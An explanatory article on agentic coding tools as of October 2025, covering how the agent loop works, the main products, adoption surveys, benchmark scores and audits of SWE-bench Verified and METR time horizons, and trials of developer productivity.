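# Agentic coding tools in October 2025: what they could do and how secure they were

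## What was an agentic coding tool in October 2025, and which ones were in use?

An agentic coding tool, or coding agent, is a program in which a language model works on software by repeatedly choosing actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and reading the results. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it with little further direction. In 2021 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, released Copilot, an earlier kind of AI tool that suggested the next few lines of code as a person typed. Agents reached the market in 2024 and spread quickly in 2025. By the end of October 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offered at least one, as did smaller firms such as Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and Cognition, the maker of Devin.

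Agents created a security problem that had hardly existed with line-by-line suggestions, which do nothing until somebody accepts them. An agent runs commands, often on the computer that holds its user's passwords and company data, and it chooses those commands partly based on text that strangers may have written.

### One task, step by step

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. An invented task can show how the loop works.

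Suppose a developer maintains the software for an online shop, and a test of its discounts has started to fail. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. The developer starts the agent in the project's folder, which is the agent's workspace, and types a request to fix the failing discount test.

The software around the model, which developers call the harness, sends the model the user's request along with a list of available tools and the text of any instruction file in the project. An instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds standing guidance, such as how to run the tests or which coding conventions the team follows.

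The model answers with a tool call, a request in a fixed format that the harness can recognise and carry out. This one searches for the discount test. The harness runs the search, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. Two more rounds add the test and the file with the discount function to the conversation. The function rounds the price before it applies the discount, so the total is a cent off. The next tool call edits the file so that the rounding comes last, and the one after it is a request to run the test. Because a command can do damage, many harnesses pause here and show a permission prompt. The developer approves the command.

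The test fails again with a different message, because it also checks the printed receipt, and the receipt code had relied on the early rounding. The harness feeds the error message back to the model like any other result. The model's next call changes the receipt code, and this time the test passes. The model then replies with a short summary and no tool call, and the harness ends the loop. Depending on its settings, the agent may also commit the change (record it in the project's history) or open a pull request, which proposes the change for others to review before anyone merges it.

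The model produced only text. The harness opened the files and started the processes, so the harness or the operating system has to enforce any firm limit on what an agent can do. The harness also added the error message to the text that already contained the developer's request and the instruction file, and the model chose its next action based on all of it.

Code completion has no such loop. The editor selects some surrounding code in advance, the model continues it, and the developer accepts or ignores the result. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes et al., 2026) identifies access to tools as the key difference, since tools let an agent search a codebase for the context it needs and use compiler errors and test results to correct its work.

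Some agents need little beyond a command line, which already gives them access to the compiler, the tests and the version history. Others connect to outside systems through MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools to use or data to read. These servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in late 2024. An MCP server for the shop's ticket system, for instance, would have let the agent read the customer complaint behind the failing test.

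Users could also choose how closely to supervise the agent. Robbes and colleagues describe how a harness could let a tool run freely, require approval each time, or block it. Some developers approved each edit individually, while others set the harness to accept everything and did other work until the agent finished or got stuck.

### Where the agents ran

Most products of autumn 2025 shared roughly this loop. They differed more in where the harness ran the tool calls: in a terminal on the developer's machine, inside a code editor, on a computer in the vendor's cloud, or in a continuous integration (CI) job. A CI job automatically builds and tests code when there is a change to the repository, which holds a project's files and their history.

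| Product | Maker | Where it worked | Project files with guidance for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Terminal, editor, cloud, CI | CLAUDE.md |
| Codex | OpenAI | Terminal, editor, cloud | AGENTS.md |
| Gemini CLI | Google | Terminal | GEMINI.md |
| Aider | Open-source project | Terminal | CONVENTIONS.md |
| Cursor | Anysphere | Editor, remote machines | .cursorrules, .cursor folder |
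| GitHub Copilot | GitHub | Editor (agent mode), cloud (coding agent) | copilot-instructions.md, AGENTS.md |
| Windsurf | Cognition | Editor | Its own rules files |
| Kiro | Amazon | Editor | .kiro folder |
| Cline | Open-source project | Editor | .clinerules |
| Jules | Google | Cloud | AGENTS.md |
| Devin | Cognition | Cloud | Its own stored guidance |

An agent in a terminal or an editor normally starts with the permissions of the person who launched it. Without further limits, it can read and change whatever that person can, including other projects, private keys, saved credentials and perhaps machines on the company's internal network. The workspace is the folder where the agent is supposed to work, but the agent can act outside it unless something enforces that limit. A mistaken delete command can destroy work unrelated to the task, and an attacker who gains control of the agent gets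 its user's access. Vendors addressed this with sandboxes, which enforce a boundary outside the model, but only some turned them on by default.

An agent can do about as much from an editor as from a terminal, even though the two feel different to use. An editor shows each change as the agent makes it, which helps the user notice a bad edit but does not by itself limit what the agent can do. Editors also have their own settings and extensions, which an agent with write access may be able to alter.

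A cloud agent works on a copy of the user's code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code*, Claude Code on the web cloned the user's repository to a virtual machine managed by Anthropic and configured internet access to match the user's settings. The agent edited and tested the code there, and the system pushed the result to a branch (a separate line of changes within the repository), from which the user could open a pull request. A bad command in such a machine damages a disposable copy rather than the developer's laptop. However, an attacker could still steal the source code and any secrets the user has placed in the environment, and the agent can still send changes back to the repository.

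GitHub called Copilot's cloud product an "asynchronous, autonomous developer agent". A user could assign it an issue (a written bug report or request), as they would to a colleague. According to Robbes and colleagues, it then made a plan, committed changes in several rounds and submitted a draft pull request that it could revise in response to comments.

CI jobs also run on disposable machines, but a stranger may be able to trigger one, for example by opening an issue on a public project, and there may be nobody present to answer a permission prompt. These jobs can also hold credentials that let them change the repository or publish a release. Workflow files define these jobs, and on 20 October 2025 a GitHub search by Robbes and colleagues found about 5,400 whose names marked them as Claude's.

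By October 2025, readers could no longer tell from a product's name where its agent ran. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) presented Codex as one product for the terminal, the editor, the web, GitHub and the phone, with tasks that could move between a developer's machine and the cloud. A claim that Codex or Claude Code was safe or unsafe therefore had to specify where it was running and with what settings.

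### The releases of 2025

Development of Aider, an open-source agent that runs in the terminal, started in 2023, and Cursor added an agent to its editor in late 2024. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI released its terminal agent, Codex CLI (command-line interface), in April and the cloud version, Codex web, in May. Robbes and colleagues plotted when the GitHub projects in their sample first showed signs of an agent. The curve steepens at the end of February and again in mid-May, when several vendors launched products close together.

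AGENTS.md began as Codex's instruction file. From August it was becoming a standard shared across vendors, and by mid-November its website listed 19 agents that read it. Teams no longer had to write the same guidance several times, and one file in a repository could give instructions to many different products.

In September, OpenAI and Anthropic released models tuned for agent work. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for use in Codex, on 15 September. It used little computation on small requests and much more on large ones, and OpenAI reported that in testing it had worked alone for more than seven hours at a time on complex tasks. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, and *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports more than 30 hours of sustained focus on multi-step tasks. Both figures are the vendors' own observations and come without failure rates for such long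 runs, so they are better evidence of the companies' aims than of what a customer could expect.

Anthropic also updated Claude Code when it released the new model. Checkpoints saved the state of the work so that users could return to an earlier point, and an extension let them use the agent in VS Code, a popular code editor. The Claude Agent SDK gave outside developers the infrastructure on which Anthropic had built Claude Code, so other companies could use it to build their own agents, for coding or other purposes.

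Anthropic followed on 20 October with Claude Code on the web, a direct counterpart to Codex's cloud version. Two more announcements in the last week of the month concerned managing several agents at once. At its Universe conference, GitHub presented Agent HQ, a plan to let customers with a paid Copilot subscription use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cognition and xAI within GitHub. GitHub's *Introducing Agent HQ* (2025) promised most of these agents "over the coming months". Codex was the only outside agent to arrive that week, in a test version of VS Code for subscribers to one of the more expensive Copilot plans. GitHub also released mission control, a control panel for assigning and following agents' work, that week.

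Cursor 2.0 came out on 29 October with Composer, the company's own model. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks* (2025) placed Composer in direct competition with the products of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models many Cursor customers had been using. Thurrott's *Cursor 2.0 Arrives with Multi-Agent Interface* reported that the new interface was organised around agents instead of files, and that users could run several agents in parallel, each on a remote machine or in its own working copy of the repository. A developer who had watched one agent edit one file in the spring could now run several and mainly review their results. Composer was built for speed, and InfoQ (2025) reported that it completed most turns in under 30 seconds.

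### How many developers used them

By the autumn of 2025, most developers used AI, but only a minority used agents. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July, and Google announced the results on 23 September in Salva's *How are developers using AI?* (2025). Ninety per cent of respondents used AI at work. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that 61% never used AI in "agent mode" and only about 17% used it that way at least once a day.

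DORA defined agent mode narrowly, as AI operating autonomously in the background and possibly making changes without direct oversight. A separate "collaborative" category covered broad, coordinated changes to a codebase. A developer who used Cursor's agent and approved each step might well have chosen "collaborative", so the 61% probably overstates how many people had never used a coding agent.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found similar results in its annual survey, which opened in May. In the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), almost 32,000 people answered a question about using AI agents at work. Of these, 14.1% used them daily, 9% weekly and 7.8% monthly or less, about 31% in all. Another 17.4% planned to start, and 37.9% had no plans to. The question covered all kinds of agents, but 84% of those who described their use named software engineering. Among respondents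 who used or developed agents, 67.9% had used GitHub Copilot and 40.8% Claude Code. The Copilot figure is hard to interpret because the name covered both the old completion feature and the agents, and because ChatGPT topped the same list at 81.7%.

Both surveys closed before the September and October releases. The best evidence for that autumn comes from the traces that agents leave in public code (instruction files, commit signatures and typical branch names). Robbes and colleagues looked for these traces in 129,134 GitHub projects at the end of October 2025, excluding forks and tiny or inactive projects, and estimated that between 15.85% and 22.60% had adopted a coding agent. A single commit was enough to count as adoption. When the group repeated the analysis in February 2026, the median project with agent-assisted commits had them in only 6.7% of its commits since adoption. However, projects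 that use agents can go undetected if users switch off the signatures or keep the instruction files private.

Traces in public repositories are a poor guide to which product led, because they partly reflect how each tool marked its work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of public repositories, attributes 1,127,201 commits in its October 2025 snapshot to Copilot's coding agent, 850,157 to Claude Code and 843 to Codex. But Codex seldom signed its commits, and instead marked its branches and pull requests. The GitHub search by Robbes and colleagues on 20 October returned about 2.1 million matches for Codex's branch names and 2.3 million for its label, many of them presumably the same pull requests.

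Use has grown a lot since. In a follow-up survey of 1,100 people in late April 2026, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 59% used agents at work and 37% used them daily. The sample was far smaller than the year before, but the increase is consistent with the GitHub data, where adoption slowed somewhat from September to December 2025 and then picked up sharply. By June 2026, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) described agents as "already ubiquitous" in its sample of newly created projects.

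### Products since renamed or replaced

Several coding tools in use in October 2025 have since been renamed or replaced. Cognition merged Windsurf and Devin into Devin Desktop, a new interface for directing several agents, which Journal du Net reviewed in June 2026 in *Test de Devin Desktop (ex Windsurf)* (2026). By August, Windsurf's web address led to Devin Desktop, according to DevTools Review's *Windsurf Is Now Devin Desktop* (2026). Google replaced Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI. Google's *Transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* set 18 June 2026 as the day the old tool would stop working for free users and individual subscribers. Users with business licences or paid API keys kept their access, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, Cursor's developer, on 14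 August 2026, according to DevTools Review's *Cursor vs Windsurf (2026)*. It has since renamed Cursor as Grok Build, as Smith (2026) reported on 2 December in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot were still among the most used coding agents under their old names in Stack Overflow's April survey. There are now also agents meant to stay with a project. Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*, writes that Devin Bots can oversee software work for days or weeks, and names Anthropic's Duet and OpenAI's Dots as rivals.

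## How capable were the tools on benchmarks?

In autumn 2025, vendors usually backed their claims about coding agents with a score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of tasks made from real bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2% of the tasks and GPT-5-Codex solved 74.5%. METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, rated tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It found that leading models succeeded about half the time at two-hour tasks. Both measures had known weaknesses at the time, and audits in 2026 found serious faults in SWE-bench Verified.

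### How SWE-bench Verified works

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of problems that each pair a GitHub issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the pull request that resolved it. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of these problems to weed out unclear descriptions and unfair tests, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The 500 problems that remained became SWE-bench Verified.

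The model gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. It explores the code, edits it and submits a change. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests, and the model has to pass all of them. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passed before the change and should still pass, which checks that the change broke nothing else. The model never sees the tests that decide the result, so it cannot work towards them as the agent in the online shop did with the failing discount test.

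Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that reviewers expected an engineer who knew the project to need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low, because when METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" bugs, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. A high score was therefore good evidence that a model could make small, well-described repairs in famous Python projects, but weaker evidence that it could handle large or vague tasks, other languages or a company's private code.

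### The scores of autumn 2025

| Model | Tasks counted | Set-up | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 500 | One attempt per task, mean of 10 trials | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 500 | Several attempts per task, best one selected | 82.0% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 500 | OpenAI's own run | 74.5% |
| GPT-5, August figure | 477 | OpenAI's own run | 74.9% |
| GPT-5, September figure | 500 | OpenAI's own run | 72.8% |

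The vendors produced all of these figures themselves. Progress had been fast. Around the release of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, Anthropic noted that no model had yet passed 50%.

Anthropic got the 82.0% by having the model make several attempts at each task in parallel. It discarded attempts that broke tests already visible in the project, then used a separate model to pick the best of the rest, without any information from the hidden tests. This extra computation raised the score, so the 77.2% is closer to the success rate developers got when they ran an agent on a bug once.

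GPT-5 has two scores because 23 of the 500 tasks would not run on OpenAI's systems when the model came out in August. OpenAI first reported 74.9% on the other 477, then fixed the problem and reported 72.8% on all 500 in September. Those scores equal about 357 and 364 solved tasks, so if the two runs were otherwise alike, GPT-5 solved only about seven of the 23 missing tasks. The specialised model, GPT-5-Codex, scored 74.5% on all 500, which is 1.7 points better than GPT-5 on the same tasks, though slightly below GPT-5's August figure.

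The gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex is 13 or 14 tasks, which is too small to rank them because the harness also affects the score. Brand and Denain cite an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% when its harness changed. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 in a simple harness with one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and prompted it to use tools more than 100 times and to write its own tests first. The 77.2% therefore doesn't measure Claude Code as customers used it. The harnesses also differed on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Anthropic ran its own models in Terminus 2 and compared them with published Gemini results from the older Terminus 1.

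OpenAI also tested refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. GPT-5-Codex scored 51.3% and GPT-5 33.9%, a much wider gap than on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks came from large, established projects in Python, Go and OCaml. In one example, passing a single variable through an application's code meant changing 3,541 lines across 232 files. An improvement is plausible because OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex on large refactorings, but OpenAI also designed the test.

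### METR's time horizon

Nearly all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small, so it cannot show how large a task an agent could handle. METR estimated this by timing how long people took to complete tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time.

METR's 2025 version had 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which ranged from seconds of human work to more than eight hours. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the institute hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and took the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it had no reliable times, it relied on expert estimates or on times from its own checks of the tasks. The models attempted the same tasks several times each, and METR fitted a curve to each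 model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The exponent β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimated that GPT-5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take humans 2 hours 17 minutes (its 50% horizon) and 80% of the time on tasks that take 26 minutes (its 80% horizon). These estimates imply a success curve with a β of about 0.83, which gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a human eight hours.

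The 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks was an average across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Some failed tasks would therefore keep failing however often a developer retried them.

METR first estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 113 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which revised the whole series, lists 122 minutes under the original method, with a 95% confidence interval of 59 to 252 minutes. GPT-5's interval, 68 to 281 minutes, covers almost the same range, so these measurements do not show which model was ahead.

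The revision, in which METR added tasks, repaired or dropped faulty ones and changed its testing software, raised GPT-5's estimate from 138 minutes to 214. METR published no figure for Sonnet 4.5 on the new set of tasks, but that model's estimate rose from 122 minutes to 164 when METR reran the old tasks on the new software. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

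Individual horizon estimates are therefore rough. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in METR (2026) that the error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and that the more important result was the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months. The trend is easier to measure because the horizons span several orders of magnitude, so a factor-of-two error affects it much less.

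METR measured these horizons on self-contained tasks, using completion times from people who were as new to the work as a freelancer would be. An engineer who knows a codebase well may need far less time for the same job. METR also normally ran models in its own harness, so its horizons may not carry over to the product that a developer used. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, but under an hour when it ran the model in Codex's harness. The comparison was inexact, and METR suspected that Codex suited a different style of work from its tasks.

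### Runs of seven and thirty hours

The vendors' reported run times, more than seven hours for GPT-5-Codex and more than 30 for Sonnet 4.5, are not directly comparable with METR's two-hour horizon. They measure how long the agent kept working, while METR's figure is how long a person would need for the task. METR found that agents were typically several times faster than people on the tasks they completed, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. It might also work on the same task all night and fail.

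For Anthropic's models, the company's reported hours of autonomous work grew much more than METR's time horizon. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic reported seven hours for Claude Opus 4 and, four months later, 30 hours for Sonnet 4.5, which it said the model had spent building an entire application. This was more than a fourfold increase. Using its original method, METR estimated time horizons of 86 minutes for Opus 4 and 122 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, an increase of about 40%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

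Agents can sustain long runs most easily when the work divides into many small pieces. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up. A refactoring that repeats a similar edit across 232 files is somewhat like this, since it can keep an agent busy for hours even if no single edit is hard. METR intends its longer tasks to be hard to divide this way. For example, each repair to a complex system might expose a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

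A long run took ability because the agent had to keep track of its goal and recover from failed tests, which earlier models often could not do for long. Even though the failure rates were missing, developers benefited from knowing that a tool could continue overnight.

### What the audits found

In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. They also warned of a high risk of contamination, meaning that the problems or their solutions were in the models' training data. Passing tests was also easier than passing human review. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that an agent's code for a few real tasks often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review.

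OpenAI's audit, published on 23 February 2026, found considerably more faults. The company examined 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its earlier model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16.4% of the full 500.

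The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model found them difficult, and unfair tests are most likely to turn up in such tasks. But 82 is the minimum number of flawed tasks, since the other 362 may have flaws too. These could include tests that are too lenient, which are hard to find by auditing tasks that a model failed.

In 49 of the 82 flawed tasks, the tests required details that the issue did not specify. One task was to make a tool read Python's type hints, but the tests required a new function with a particular name that the description did not mention, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for work that the issue did not describe. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug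 but failed because of the other two.

Flaws like these lower scores by causing correct work to fail. A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%. Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% with selection, only eight tasks short of that.

Training on the answers, by contrast, raises scores. A model that has seen the original fix can reproduce it without solving the problem, and it may also know a name that an unfair test requires but the description omits. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, a later model, had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. Flawed tasks therefore favour a model that remembers the answer over one that reasons well from the description. There is no simple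 way to correct for this because nobody outside the labs knows how much each model had seen.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three sometimes reproduced the original fixes or exact details of the task text. These models are newer than those in the table above, so this is indirect evidence about GPT-5-Codex and Sonnet 4.5. But the developers of those two models had access to the same public projects, and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and so has an interest in how people regard it, though it published examples that others can check, including some from its own model.

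OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of the benchmark. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

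The SWE-bench Pro audit also covered tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that failed all the broken ones could score at most 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them, whether through lenient tests, good guesses or memory.

### Scores in late 2026

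SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the leading models. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" (*SWE-bench Verified*). It also rebuilt its harness in February 2026, and the scores of the models it retested rose significantly, so its older and newer results can't be compared.

METR's original tasks also became too easy. In early 2026 it measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit, although the model still sometimes misread subtle instructions.

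METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is nearly twenty times as long as the two-hour tasks models could finish in autumn 2025, though the two sets of tasks differ. The models did worse when success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

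Newer benchmarks have lower top scores because their tasks are harder. Terminal-Bench-Science, from the team behind Terminal-Bench, is built from scientists' own work and has 70 tasks in its first release. Claude Opus 5 leads it with 30.0%, running in Claude Code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies to reduce the risk of contamination. Its best result in September was 38.8%, for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, but it has only ten tasks, so solving one more or one fewer would change a score by ten points. Both benchmarks list the harness beside the model. Vendors often still omit the harness from their own announcements, and *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) argues that this makes their published scores hard to compare.

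## How much did the tools help in real software work?

The coding agents of 2025 were less useful in practice than their benchmark scores suggested, but nobody has measured the difference well. A METR review published in March 2026 found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the SWE-bench tests. In a METR trial published in July 2025, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. A second trial, which began that August, found signs of a modest speedup, which METR believes is an underestimate.

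### What maintainers thought of the patches

The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, want code that passes the tests and that others can read and build on. METR asked four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches meant to fix bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The patches were for three of the benchmark's 12 projects: scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing). Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote them. The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub without being told its source, and either accepted it or requested changes.

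Reviewers are not entirely consistent and might reject even a good human patch. To correct for this, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore scored 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that had passed the tests. Across all tasks, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points.

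The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were badly written, for instance long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not properly fix the bug even though they passed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 improved on the earlier Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

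METR also calculated time horizons from these results. Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant getting the maintainers' approval. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks, but METR is confident that the gap between them is large.

Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, though a developer could have given it more attempts and feedback. Human contributors normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers also had no CI results, because METR could not run them on the old versions of the projects. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

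METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 bugs, it found only one where the tests rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit suggests that unfair tests were more common than that. If so, the true gap is smaller than 24 points, but the finding about patches that passed would not change.

### The trial of early 2025

A patch that needs more work can still save time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 to measure whether AI saved developers time. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly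 used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%. Developers' impressions of how much time an agent saves are therefore weak evidence, even when they have just finished the work.

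The projects were hard for an AI tool to help with because they averaged 1.1 million lines of code, had high standards for contributions, and were already familiar to the developers. Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before. The researchers examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five had contributed, many of them specific to this setting. They warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of work or for later models. The trial also ended before the release of GPT-5-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which developers could use in October.

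### The follow-up that began in August 2025

METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers in its second trial, which covered autumn 2025. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones.

Both trials report the effect of AI as a percentage change in working time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

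A negative value therefore means that developers finished sooner. Some summaries of the second trial misread its −18% as a slowdown.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

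Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so chance alone could explain the apparent speedups. METR had a more serious concern about who took part and which tasks they submitted, and called the data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. Lower pay probably added to the problem, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that could take two hours with AI but would take 20 without it. If a developer submits nine tasks on which AI makes no difference and withholds a tenth task like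 that one, the trial records no benefit from AI.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found some support for this. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the kind of tasks that participants had a reason to withhold.

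The measurements had other problems. Some developers started a second task while an agent worked on the first, which made it hard to say how long either had taken. Some left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said the quality of their work differed with and without AI. By February 2026, METR believed that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but it based this partly on conversations with participants and considered its data very weak evidence of the size of the change.

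### What happened to agents' pull requests

The trials covered a few dozen volunteers. For a wider view, Li, Zhang and Hassan built AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five coding agents on GitHub, which they describe in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). It contained 456,535 pull requests as of 22 June 2025, and the release that *AIDev* (2026) describes contains 932,791.

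Li and colleagues found that maintainers of popular projects had merged 76.8% of human pull requests and a smaller share of each agent's. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a later version of the data, which ran to the end of July 2025, and included only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. It reports much higher merge rates.

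| Agent | Merged, Li and colleagues | Merged, Pinna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65.3% | 77.9% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 71.9% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 74.5% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 68.0% |

Part of the difference arises because Li and colleagues included pull requests that were still open in their totals. Without them, Copilot's rate rises from 38.2% to about 54% and Codex's from 65.3% to about 75%. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) gives averages of 45% for Copilot and 83% for Codex. The order of the tools is also uncertain. Codex comes first in all three analyses, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference between Codex and Claude Code. It puts Claude Code's odds of a merge at 3.6 times Copilot's and 7.1 times Devin's.

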